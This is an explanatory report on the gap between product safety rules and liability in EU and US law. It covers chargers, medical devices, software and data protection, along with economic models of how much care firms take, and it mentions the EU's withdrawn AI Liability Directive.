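# What happens when safety rules arrive years before liability

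## Safety rules, liability and the gap between them

Governments have two main legal tools for making products safer. Safety rules are requirements that a product or its developer must meet before or during sale, whether or not anyone is harmed. Liability is the duty to compensate people the product has harmed, which victims enforce in court. Lawyers and economists often call these ex ante (before the event) regulation and ex post (after the event) liability. Most products in rich countries fall under both, but in several fields usable liability came years after the safety rules. The gap is the period in between, when safety rules apply but victims have no usable claim because none exists, they cannot prove it or collect on it, or the law bars it.

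A phone charger is a good product on which to see both instruments at work. It is cheap and familiar, it runs on mains electricity, and a bad one can kill. European Union law is a convenient place to look, because one directive holds the safety rules for chargers and another holds the liability. (A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law.)

### The charger before the sale

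The safety rules are in the European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), usually known as the Low Voltage Directive. It covers equipment rated between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current, which includes anything that plugs into a wall socket. Euronorm's *Low Voltage Directive Explained* lists phone chargers among the covered products. The directive's central requirement is that companies may sell electrical equipment only if it does not endanger people, domestic animals or property when installed, maintained and used as intended.

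That is too general for an engineer to work out how far apart two wires should be. Standards organisations write technical standards that set out the measurements and tests for a type of product. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when a European standards organisation writes it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the EU publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a charger built to the standard meets the legal requirement. Makers can ignore the standard, but then they have to show in another way that the charger is safe.

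Next comes conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets the safety rules before sale. For a charger, the maker does this alone. It draws up technical documentation, checks the design and the production process, and then, in the words of the European Union's procedure, "declares on his sole responsibility" that the product complies. Only then may it add the CE mark, the maker's indication that a product meets the EU rules that require the mark. No outsider needs to have examined the charger, although the mark is easily mistaken for an official seal of approval.

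Legislators chose this deliberately, reasoning that the maker knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore best placed to do the check. For riskier products, including many medical devices, EU law brings in a notified body, a private certifier that an EU state authorises to assess conformity. The state's notifying authority tells the Commission and the other member states that it has designated the certifier and that the certifier meets the legal requirements. The Commission lists all such bodies in a database named NANDO, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Notification*. The CE mark can therefore stand for quite different amounts of scrutiny. It appears on toys, machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment and drones, according to *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the British accountancy body ICAEW.

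Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can test a charger and order its maker or importer to fix it, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from buyers. They can do this even to a charger that meets every rule, if it turns out to be dangerous.

Hungary's consumer protection authority has tested USB chargers for several years. NATCP (2026) reported that 80% of the chargers in the first phase of its 2026 inspection failed the safety test, after 85% in 2023, 92% in 2024 and 87% in 2025. The authority picked chargers because they drew exceptionally many complaints, so these shares probably overstate the danger of the average charger. But every charger that failed either lacked a CE mark or carried one it was not entitled to. According to NATCP's *Dangerous USB chargers recalled by consumer protection authority*, the usual cause of a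 shock hazard is poor separation between the mains side and the low-voltage side, and the packaging often looks so good that buyers cannot tell the charger is unsafe. Consumer groups found similar problems on online marketplaces. They bought 162 necklaces, baby toys and USB chargers from sellers on Temu and Shein, and the German broadcaster DW reported that 110 of them fell short of EU standards. Some of the chargers overheated.

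### The charger after an injury

Suppose one of these chargers gives its owner a serious shock and sets fire to her desk. The inspector can have the model recalled, and the state may fine the maker, but neither step pays her hospital bill. She needs a claim for that, which is a legal right, enforceable in court, to demand compensation.

The law limits the compensation, called damages, that the owner can claim. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which governs products first sold from 9 December 2026, she can claim for her injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), for the desk, and for files that the charger destroyed. She cannot claim for the desk if she used it only for work, or for the files if she used them for work at all. Nor can she use this law to recover the price of the charger. Compensation for lost data is new and is not available under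 the 1985 directive, which still governs products sold before 9 December 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) lists it among the main changes for German consumers, together with the extension of the law to apps, software and AI systems. The owner may also have suffered non-material damage, which is harm other than injury or financial loss, such as distress or loss of control over personal data. The directive leaves it to national law whether she can be compensated for distress that follows from her injury.

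What she has to prove depends on the type of liability. Fault-based liability requires proof that someone was careless or breached a duty. Our charger owner would have to show that somebody skipped a test or approved a bad design in a factory she has never seen, possibly on another continent. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. For products, it usually requires proof of a defect instead, and the maker has to pay even if it took every reasonable care. EU product liability is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may reasonably expect or that the law demands, and an expert can often judge that from the charger alone.

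Strict liability has limits. A maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. Some lawyers also doubt that strict and fault-based liability are as distinct as they look. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, calls EU product liability only "supposedly strict" and its contrast with fault-based liability fictional. The reason for doubt is clearest with a faulty design, because a court deciding how safe a charger ought to have been has to ask something close to what a careful designer would have done.

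The charger's owner bears the burden of proof, so she loses if the court remains unsure about the defect, the damage or the causal link between them. Presumptions ease this burden, because the court treats what is presumed as proved unless the maker disproves it. The court presumes that the charger was defective if the owner shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It also presumes a defect if the maker refuses to hand over evidence after a court has ordered it to. Once the owner has established a defect, and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link as well. The directive adds a broader presumption for cases of great technical complexity, where the owner need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

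These provisions address a problem of proof that courts had already faced. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Two years later, in a vaccine case, the court allowed national judges to infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. Mondaq's *Defective by design* treats the vaccine ruling as a forerunner of the presumptions in the new directive.

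An owner who wins a claim may still not be paid. If the maker is based outside the EU, the owner can also claim against the importer or the maker's representative in the EU, or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the charger. Any of them may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, and so only partly deterred by them. Liability insurance is the usual remedy. The maker pays a regular premium, and the insurer pays the damages if a claim succeeds, up to an agreed limit. The 2024 directive does not require makers to buy it, and mentions insurance only once, in a list of topics the Commission must report on by December 2030.

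### What each instrument is for

Safety rules aim to prevent harm. Prevention matters most where money is a poor substitute for what the victim lost, and where buyers cannot see the danger for themselves, as with an unsafe charger in good packaging. The rules also apply equally to makers that have no assets or never expect a lawsuit, which must produce the same technical documentation as a famous brand. Their weakness is that someone must know in advance what to require and then check that makers comply.

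Liability aims to compensate people after harm, which safety rules do not do. Fines under the AI Act, the EU's main body of safety rules for artificial intelligence, can punish a company without giving the victim anything. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, made this point, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Liability can also prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them, including injuries that no rule-writer thought of. But liability gives a developer very little reason to change a design unless victims can, in practice, win their claims and collect.

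### Three kinds of gap

In some fields, a breach of a safety rule does not by itself give victims a right to sue. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on them. It originally also required every member state to let victims sue over breaches, but a 2026 revision deleted that provision (Rühl 2026, *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*). Member states may still create such a claim, and Rühl urges them to. In a state that does not, companies still have the duty, but victims cannot claim compensation simply because a company breached it.

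In other cases, a claim exists but the victim cannot prove it or collect on it. The fire that destroys the desk may also destroy the charger, which is the best evidence of a defect. Or an expert may find the defect, but the maker has gone bankrupt. In that case, the 2024 directive allows, but does not require, member states to use compensation schemes, preferably ones that do not draw on public money.

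The law can also bar a claim that the victim could otherwise prove and collect on. Liability under the EU's product liability directive normally expires ten years after the product first went on sale, or 25 years where an injury was slow to appear, so someone whose charger catches fire in its eleventh year has no claim under the directive. Other legal rules, called compliance shields, block or weaken a claim because the maker met the safety rules. The EU has a narrow one, under which a maker is not liable if it proves that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. A CE mark alone does not prove this.

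The three can overlap, but they call for different fixes. A legislature can create a missing claim or lift a bar with a single statute. Better rules of evidence help claimants prove their case but do not help them collect from a defendant who cannot pay.

### What it means for liability to come late

Even during the gap, nearly every legal system lets a person sue someone whose carelessness injured them, and that right is usually much older than the safety rules. The 2024 directive leaves such national claims in place alongside its own. So "liability came later" usually means that a usable form of it came later: liability without proof of carelessness, a presumption that helps with proof, or a defendant who can pay.

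Artificial intelligence is a current example. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). According to Hacker, the directive would have changed procedure, mainly by giving claimants access to evidence and a set of presumptions, while claims would still have rested on national fault-based law. It would not have created a new right to sue, so its withdrawal left people harmed by AI with the claims they already had and the same difficulty proving them. When the European Parliament took up the subject again in October 2026, the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked why AI companies should escape a standard that applies to the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that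 the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

That exchange reflects a disagreement about whether safety rules can stand in for liability, and if so for how long. Older fields offer evidence on how developers behave when they face inspectors but hardly any lawsuits, and on whether existing safety rules help the victims or the makers once lawsuits become possible. They also offer evidence on whom victims sue if the manufacturer has no money, and whether insurers can price a risk that has produced almost no claims. The answers matter a good deal for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because Europe and the United States are introducing safety rules and liability in different orders.

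## What came late in product safety, medical devices and data protection

The official texts show that safety rules for electrical goods in Europe came more than a decade before liability. For most other goods the two arrived almost together, and for European medical devices liability came first. This differs from the common description of product safety, medical devices and data protection as fields where liability came years after safety rules. Usually only part of liability came late, such as a claim against one particular defendant or help in proving a defect.

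The European dates in the table are for laws of the EU and its predecessor, the European Economic Community. National safety rules and national rights to sue a careless manufacturer are often older.

| Field | First safety rules | First liability statute | Liability usable from | What was late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods, Europe | 1973 (Low Voltage Directive) | 1985 (Directive 85/374) | 1988 to 1998, depending on the country | Liability without proof of carelessness |
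| Other ordinary goods, Europe | From 1987, by product type; general duty in 1992 | 1985 (Directive 85/374) | 1988 to 1998, depending on the country | Help with proof |
| Software, Europe | 1993, for software that a medical device needs in order to work | 2024 (Directive 2024/2853) | 9 December 2026 | Strict liability of the software's developer |
| Medical devices, Europe | 1990 and 1993 | 1985 (Directive 85/374) | 1988 to 1998, depending on the country | Claims against certifiers, duties of financial cover, help with proof |
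| Personal data, Europe | 1995 (Data Protection Directive) | 1995 (same directive) | 2018, for most victims | Compensation for non-material damage |
| Medical devices, United States | 1976 (federal law) | None; courts developed strict liability from 1963 | 1960s onwards, state by state | The safety rules |

### Electrical goods: rules in 1973, strict liability in 1985

The Council of the European Communities adopted the original Low Voltage Directive, *Council Directive 73/23/EEC*, on 19 February 1973. It already contained the central safety requirement that applies to a phone charger today. It also barred member states from keeping out a complying product on safety grounds. This was the law's main purpose, and its opening paragraphs justify it by the differences between national safety rules, which impeded trade. Member states had eighteen months to apply the directive, except Denmark, which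 had five years.

The directive contained nothing on compensation. Someone injured by a badly insulated kettle in 1980 had to rely on national law, which in most member states required proof that the maker had been careless. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive relating to the approximation of the laws* (1976) said that most such victims were unprotected in practice, because an individual normally cannot see inside a large company's production process. Some national laws presumed carelessness, but a maker could rebut this by proving it had taken every precaution. So there was a gap for electrical goods, in which victims could bring a claim but most could not prove it.

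The size of the gap is harder to judge, because the Commission was arguing for its own proposal and gave no count of failed claims. The gap also varied between member states. *Product Liability* (1977), an Irish parliamentary committee's report on the proposal, noted that some of them already held manufacturers liable without fault.

### Nine years from proposal to directive

EU Monitor's *COM(1976)372* (1976), a database entry on the legislation, dates the proposal 23 July 1976. The Commission presented it to the Council on 9 September. It would have made producers liable for harm from any defect, including one that nobody could have detected when the product went on sale. To keep that risk insurable, the Commission proposed capping liability for all injuries caused by a single defect at 25 million European units of account (a forerunner of the euro). The proposal covered farm produce and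 gave member states eighteen months to pass their own laws.

Ministers finally adopted the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) on 25 July 1985. By then they had reversed both main terms. A maker could escape liability for an undetectable defect, through the "development risks defence", unless a member state removed that defence. Liability had no ceiling unless a member state set one, which had to be at least 70 million ECU, the currency unit of the time. The directive now excluded unprocessed farm produce, though member states could include it. They had three years to implement the directive.

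The British government said that disagreements between member states over the two reversed terms, the defence and the ceiling, had also held up the directive for several years. Its minister, Lord Lucas of Chilworth, gave this explanation in a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 30 July 1985 vol 467 cc161-7* (1985). Baroness Burton of Coventry, who had pressed ministers on the subject for most of that time, thought the only alternative to the compromise was another decade or more without agreement.

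Eleven weeks earlier, the Council of the European Communities had agreed on a plan for safety rules, known as the New Approach, in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). The plan was meant to restart a stalled programme. The Community had been writing technical requirements into a separate directive for each product, and the Commission wanted to stop these directives from multiplying. Under the new plan, a directive would set only the essential safety requirements for a broad category of products and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Low Voltage Directive had worked in much this way since 1973, and the resolution extended the method to other goods.

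The resolution did not bind any manufacturer. It was a template for directives that the Council had yet to adopt. The first, on simple pressure vessels, came in 1987, and one on toys followed in 1988. Goods outside these categories, including garden chairs, had no European safety rules for several more years. The European Commission first proposed a general duty to sell only safe products in its *Proposal for a Council Directive concerning general product safety* (June 1989). The Council adopted that duty in 1992, seven years after it had agreed on strict liability for those goods.

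National law sometimes brought safety rules and liability even closer together. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 introduced strict liability in Part I and a general safety requirement for consumer goods in Part II.

### Slow national adoption

The deadline for national laws was 30 July 1988, three years after the member states received formal notice of the directive. Nine of the twelve member states missed it. The European Commission's consultation paper *Liability for defective products* (1999) lists the dates. The British law took effect on 1 March 1988 and the Italian one on 24 May, and Greece issued a decree that year. Denmark and Portugal followed in 1989, Germany and the Netherlands in 1990, Belgium and Ireland in 1991 and Spain in 1994. France passed its law on 19 May 1998, almost ten years late. By then Austria, Norway, Switzerland, Hungary and Japan, none of which were member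 states at the deadline, had similar laws in force.

The directive also excluded products that had gone on sale before the relevant national law took effect. A heater sold in Madrid in June 1994 was not covered by strict liability, however long its owner kept it.

The Commission took France to the European Court of Justice in November 1991. *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* (Tesauro, 1992), the advice to the judges, reports that France admitted the failure and answered that its parliament was considering a draft law. The court ruled against France in January 1993, but the law took another five years. *Rapport d'information sur le Livre vert de la Commission européenne* (Rivasi, 2000), a report for the French National Assembly, attributes most of the delay to a long argument over the development risks defence, which French law had never recognised. The Commission then objected to the new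 law, partly for being too generous to victims. The law let them claim for small property losses that the directive excluded, and it treated professional suppliers as producers. The court ruled against this version in 2002, and by 2005 the Commission was asking the court for a financial penalty because France had not complied.

Rivasi's findings suggest that French victims already had a usable claim before France adopted the statute in 1998. French law gave consumers broader protection than the directive, and victims preferred to rely on it, as the directive allowed. France adopted the statute last partly because French victims had less need of it.

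Victims elsewhere did not use the new laws much either. The European Commission's *Application of Directive 85/374 on Liability for Defective Products* (2001) counted about 30 court decisions in Germany, 20 to 25 in Austria, 19 in Portugal, three in the United Kingdom, two in Italy and none in France, Greece or Luxembourg. The total for all the countries it listed was under a hundred, more than fifteen years after the directive's adoption. This was partly because most cases never reached a judge. German and Dutch insurers estimated that parties settled 90% of claims out of court. Victims could also often recover more under older national laws, because these covered distress, losses under 500 euros and damage to the product itself. In Germany, courts had moved ordinary negligence law close to liability without fault. Claims under the directive rose between 2006 and 2010 in several countries,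 including France, Germany and Spain, according to a later Commission report as summarized on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

### Software

Software fits the conventional story of rules first and liability later better than most goods do. The 1985 directive applied to "all movables", which the Commission's 1999 paper interpreted as material objects. A faulty program inside a machine could make the machine defective, and the machine's manufacturer would then be strictly liable. But a program sold by itself was not clearly a product, so an injured person could not count on a strict liability claim against its developer. Safety rules already covered some software by 1999, because the 1993 directive on medical devices applied to software that a device needed to work. The 2024 directive settles whether software is a product by naming it as one.

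### Medical devices in Europe

The 1985 directive made no exception for medical devices, so strict liability covered them as soon as each member state passed its law. Their safety rules came afterwards, except in the countries that were slowest to adopt the directive, such as France. The Low Voltage Directive had expressly excluded electrical equipment for medical purposes. The Community adopted a directive on active implants such as pacemakers in 1990, one on medical devices generally in 1993 and one on laboratory diagnostics in 1998. All three belonged to the New Approach, and the framework began as a way to remove trade barriers, according to *EU MDD 93/42/EEC*, a technical reference work.

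Some things a patient might need to win a case and collect damages did come late, however. The 1985 directive says that the manufacturer, the makers of components and raw materials, the importer, any company that puts its own name on the product and, if nobody can identify the producer, the supplier can be liable, but it does not list certifiers. This omission mattered little until the device directives gave certifiers, known as notified bodies, the job of checking riskier devices. It became important when the French maker of the PIP breast implants went bankrupt and patients looked for somebody else to sue.

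The directive also did not require manufacturers to have the means to pay compensation. In the Lords debate of July 1985, Lord Airedale pointed out that not all small firms would insure unless the law made them, and that people injured by the products of uninsured firms could be left without a remedy. Lord Lucas replied that the government did not intend to make insurance compulsory and that, as he understood it, all businesses had product liability cover. EU law did not require medical device makers to arrange financial cover until the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect for most purposes in May 2021.

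Help for injured people in proving their claims took longest to arrive. Article 4 of the 1985 directive placed the whole burden of proof on them. The Court of Justice eased this burden for implanted heart devices in 2015. The first general presumptions in the legislation apply only to products sold from December 2026, 41 years after the Council adopted strict liability.

### American devices: lawsuits before rules

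In the United States, product liability for medical devices came well before federal safety rules. In *Directive 85/374*, Ueffing traces American product liability as a separate subject to *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a 1963 judgment in which California's highest court held the maker of a power tool strictly liable. Other states followed. Congress had long required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve new drugs, but it left the introduction of new devices largely to the states.

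The US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) describes how medical devices came under federal oversight. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, went on sale in 1970. Doctors later linked it to serious infections, several deaths and a large number of pregnancies, and thousands of damages claims followed. Many people concluded that lawsuits alone could not manage the risks of dangerous devices. In 1970 California began requiring approval before devices could be sold, and by 1976 thirteen states had some form of device law. That year Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which created federal oversight.

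The Dalkon Shield injuries, the first lawsuits and a legal system in which victims could sue all came before the 1976 law, but many of the claims reached the courts after 1976. Congress therefore had a documented failure to respond to, but not a finished record of litigation. This order also meant that women had to be hurt before anyone was required to show the FDA that such a device was safe.

The Amendments sorted devices by risk. Elastic bandages had to meet only general controls. Manufacturers of the riskiest new devices, such as replacement heart valves, had to submit detailed evidence of safety and effectiveness to get premarket approval. But Congress let devices already on sale stay on the market without approval until the FDA wrote a regulation requiring it, and let new devices be sold without full approval if they were "substantially equivalent" to an exempt one. In 2005 the FDA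 cleared 3,148 devices by this route and gave full approval to 32.

The 1976 law also stopped states from imposing device requirements that differed from the federal ones. In *Riegel* the Supreme Court held that this barred ordinary state-law claims challenging the safety of a device with full approval. Congress had passed the law partly because devices had injured patients, but it took away much of the right to sue from patients with fully approved devices.

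### Data protection

In European data protection, the rules and the right to compensation came in the same law. The Data Protection Directive of October 1995 set conditions for handling personal data and, in Article 23, entitled people to compensation for damage from unlawful handling. Member states had until October 1998 to apply it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in May 2018, with a right to compensation that expressly covers non-material damage. The Court of Justice began to define that right in 2023.

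### Why liability reform tends to lag

Manufacturers had more to gain from safety rules than from liability. A maker that met the Low Voltage Directive could sell in every member state, and the New Approach was meant to extend this to other goods. Paul Channon, a British trade minister, said that the government and industry had both pressed for the new arrangements, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 22 May 1985 vol 79 c450W* (1985). Two months later, when the Council adopted the liability directive, the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) complained that it would add burdens to industry without harmonising European law. The trade association for electrical manufacturers, whose members had benefited from the 1973 Low Voltage Directive for a decade, also criticised the liability directive harshly.

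The Commission's 1976 proposal had explained that strict liability would move the cost of injuries to the producer, which would spread it over the price of all its products. Under fault-based liability, producers mostly avoided that cost because the difficulty of proof "usually safeguards the producer from claims". The Commission also argued that reform would help the common market, because manufacturers in countries with strict liability were competing against others with lower costs. That gave producers in those countries a reason to support reform. Producers elsewhere would lose a protection, and they could already sell across borders without the reform.

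Private law, which covers contracts, property and compensation between private parties, is also national. One electrical safety standard can replace another with little effect on other rules, but a new liability rule has to fit into a country's existing law on fault, evidence and damages. The Council's directive left non-material damage to national law and preserved existing national claims alongside the new one. It also gave countries options on farm produce, development risks and a liability ceiling because, according to the Commission's 2001 report, their legal traditions differed. Finland and Luxembourg removed the development risks defence, Spain removed it for food and medicines, and Germany, Spain and Portugal set ceilings.

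This mattered more because the treaty article behind the 1985 directive required unanimity, so a single government could block the whole law over one defence. The Low Voltage Directive rested on the same article, which suggests that unanimity causes long delays mainly where national traditions differ widely. Since 1987 most laws for the common market have needed only a qualified majority, so the voting rule cannot explain why victims waited until 2024 for help with proof.

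People on both sides of the argument tend to blame lobbying for the delay from 1976 to 1985. *Product liability in the European Community*, a law article for American businesses, attributes it to "years of intense lobbying", political manoeuvring and amendments. *Product Liability Directive*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a ten-year battle. But in a Lords debate at the time, Lord Lucas blamed governments. He said that some trade bodies had begun in favour and ended against, that others had done the reverse, and that the CBI had changed its position several times. Governments may have been repeating what their industries told them, but the debate does not show whether they were.

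The evidence is clearer for the next round of reform. In 1999 the Commission asked whether the directive needed changing. CMS Law-Now's *Reform Issues* (1999), a law firm's note to clients, urged manufacturers and insurers to keep lobbying. The firm expected consumer groups to ask for a reversed burden of proof and an end to the development risks defence, the ten-year limit and the ceiling, and it thought the issues might take two or three years to resolve. Rivasi found that manufacturers and insurers opposed most of the Commission's ideas, arguing that they would raise costs and weaken innovation. The French, German, British and Finnish governments also resisted a thorough revision. The EU eased the burden of proof in 2024 but kept both the development risks defence and the ten-year limit.

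A shortage of lawsuits also gave governments a reason to leave the law alone. In 1995 the Commission decided against proposing changes because experience with the directive was still too limited. In the 1999 consultation, Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and the United Kingdom replied that no concrete information justified changes in favour of consumers. But a heavy burden of proof discourages lawsuits, so one would expect few cases whether the law worked well or victims could not use it. Rivasi instead attributed the low number of cases to victims winning under older national laws. The Commission acknowledged that its statistics were incomplete, and nobody could tell from them how many people were going without compensation.

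## What a developer does when no damages claim is expected

A manufacturer that expects few damages claims has less reason to spend money on safety than one that expects many. Since the 1980s economists have studied how much less, using simple models in which a firm chooses how careful to be and then may cause an accident. These models help explain the gap between safety rules and liability because they separate the effect of a rule from the effect of a possible lawsuit. Firms in the models are probably more calculating than real ones, so the results are safer to read as tendencies than as forecasts.

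### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much of the early work. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), he named four factors that determine whether rules or lawsuits better suit a given danger.

The choice between liability and safety rules depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Someone cutting down a tree in the garden knows far more about the danger to the neighbour's garage than an official could, and the threat of a claim gives them a reason to use that knowledge. For the long-term effects of a chemical, the official may well know more. The choice also depends on whether whoever causes the harm can pay for it, and on how likely they are to escape a lawsuit. That chance is high when an illness appears decades later, has several possible causes, or affects so many people so slightly that none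 of them finds it worth suing. Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts and lawyers cost money only after someone gets hurt, whereas inspectors draw salaries regardless.

Shavell put the argument into a formula in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

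x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

A firm that spends x on care has an expected total cost of x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, q is the chance that a victim sues, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The formula uses the smaller of h and y because a firm cannot pay more than it has. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm spends less than that whenever q is below 1 or its assets are smaller than the harm. In a complete liability gap q is zero, so the firm's only cost is x, and it minimises that cost by spending nothing on care.

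A safety rule works whatever q and y are, but in the model the regulator cannot see how much harm each firm could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so the least dangerous firms spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. When firms face both a rule and liability, each takes the level of care the rule requires or the level the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is higher.

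### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A maker chooses one of four levels of care for its product, A to D. An accident costs the victims 10 million euros if the product is ordinary and 30 million if it is dangerous. Where victims can sue, they recover their loss one time in three. The table gives all costs in millions of euros.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Care plus expected harm, ordinary | Care plus expected harm, dangerous | Care plus expected damages, ordinary | Care plus expected damages, dangerous |
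|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 5% | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 2% | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| D | 1.00 | 1% | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The two columns headed "care plus expected harm" give the combined cost to the maker and victims. For both products, that cost is lowest at level C. D prevents a few more accidents, but the extra care costs more than the harm it avoids. A table in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) also shows, with different numbers, that moderate care is better than either none or a great deal. The last two columns give the cost to the maker alone when victims can sue.

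Suppose the safety rule requires B. That is too low for either product, but a sensible regulator could still choose it, because B is the best level for any product whose accidents cost between 4 million and about 8.3 million euros. A regulator who had to write one rule for a whole category would pick B if the average accident in that category cost 6 million.

With the rule and no liability, both makers stop at B, because going further costs money and brings them nothing. With liability and no rule, the ordinary maker picks A, because moving to B would cost it 0.2 million and save only 0.17 million in expected damages. The dangerous maker picks C, where it expects to pay 0.65 million in total, compared with 0.7 million at B. With both, the ordinary maker picks B because the rule requires it, and the dangerous maker picks C because of liability.

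So the gap doesn't affect the ordinary product, but it moves the dangerous one from C down to B. The total cost of each dangerous product rises by 0.65 million, from 1.05 million to 1.7 million, because the maker saves 0.25 million on care but the people it might injure bear an extra 0.9 million of expected harm.

The regulator could avoid this loss by requiring C, but C would be wasteful for the milder products in the category. A liability statute alone does not guarantee that the dangerous maker will choose C, because it prefers C by only a small margin. If victims recovered one time in four instead of one in three, the maker would stop at B.

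### Makers that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. A firm with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000, since it can lose no more than that. Shavell imagined an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company might build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely. It would also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay.

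If the dangerous maker in the example has assets of only 5 million euros, it expects to pay 0.17 million in damages even at level A, which is less than the 0.2 million that B would cost. Under liability alone it therefore picks A and leaves others facing 3 million in expected harm. Liability alone would lead it to choose C only if its assets exceeded 25 million.

| Instruments in force | Ordinary maker | Dangerous maker | Dangerous maker with assets of 5 million |
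|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | B | B | B |
| Liability alone | A | C | A |
| Both | B | C | B |

The maker with 5 million behaves the same during the gap as after it, because only the rule keeps it at B. The loss of safety during the gap comes from makers that are both dangerous and rich enough to worry about a lawsuit. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, modeled the same difference between large and small American device makers and found signs of it in their safety records.

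Shavell showed that fault-based liability gives thinly capitalised firms a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, more care only makes a payout less likely, whereas under fault-based liability a firm that takes the care the court demands owes nothing. If the court demanded C in the example, a dangerous maker would choose it with assets of just over 15 million instead of 25 million. But this assumes that victims win equally often under both systems, and most have more trouble proving carelessness than proving a defect. If they recovered only one time in ten, even a maker able to pay the full 30 million would go back to A.

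Pommey (2026) showed that the way a penalty is split between an employer and the employee responsible for safety matters when either of them might be unable to pay. In the standard theory, the split makes no difference.

### Why use both

Until the late 1980s, economists mostly treated rules and liability as alternatives and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, noted that this fitted actual policy badly, because the two usually operate together. American drug companies, for instance, had to test their products before sale and could also face strict liability afterwards.

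Shavell's argument for using both regulation and liability rested on firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, and on harm that never leads to a lawsuit. Kolstad and colleagues set those problems aside and looked at fault-based liability when firms do not know how much care a court will demand. Extra care then makes an accident less likely and improves the odds that a court will find the firm careful enough. A firm that is nearly sure what the court will require tends to take slightly too much care, to avoid being found at fault. A firm that has very little idea takes too little, because extra spending does not reliably protect it. Their example of the second situation was a new technology, genetic engineering.

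In this model, a safety rule sets a minimum for the firm's guesses about how much care a court will require, since the firm knows that no court will accept less than the rule does. The rule always increases care, so it helps when firms would otherwise take too little and does harm when they would take too much. The original proof lacked a step, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) supplied in a comment under the same title, using one mild extra assumption.

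Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found both arguments unsatisfying. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a rule set at the ideal level would be enough on its own, so it is unclear why liability is needed. Shavell's argument assumed that courts would keep making the same mistake. If only one victim in three recovers, a court could award three times the harm, and the firm's expected damages would then equal the harm it causes. In the worked example, this would lead both makers to C without any rule, provided that the ordinary one could pay 30 million and the dangerous one 90 million. Schmitz proved that if all firms are equally rich and courts scale up damages in this way, using both instruments is never better than using the better one alone.

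But firms are not equally rich, and Schmitz thought this a simpler reason for combining safety rules with liability, since the rule controls the poor firms and liability the rich ones. A regulator could in principle require more of poor firms than of rich ones, which would again make it pointless to apply both to the same firm. Schmitz conceded that people might reject this as unequal treatment. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine them. Compensation can never fully make up for death or serious injury, so fault-based liability is not enough on its own.

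In the models of Shavell, Schmitz, and Kolstad and colleagues, the regulator should set a safety rule lower when liability is also in force than when the rule works alone. Shavell gave a numerical example in which accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000. The best rule on its own requires $86.12 of care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and nine in ten accidents lead to a lawsuit, the best rule falls to $70, and all firms except those whose accidents would cost the least choose to spend more than that. If firms have $60,000 and only half of accidents lead to a lawsuit, the best rule goes back up to $86.12, because liability is too weak to add anything.

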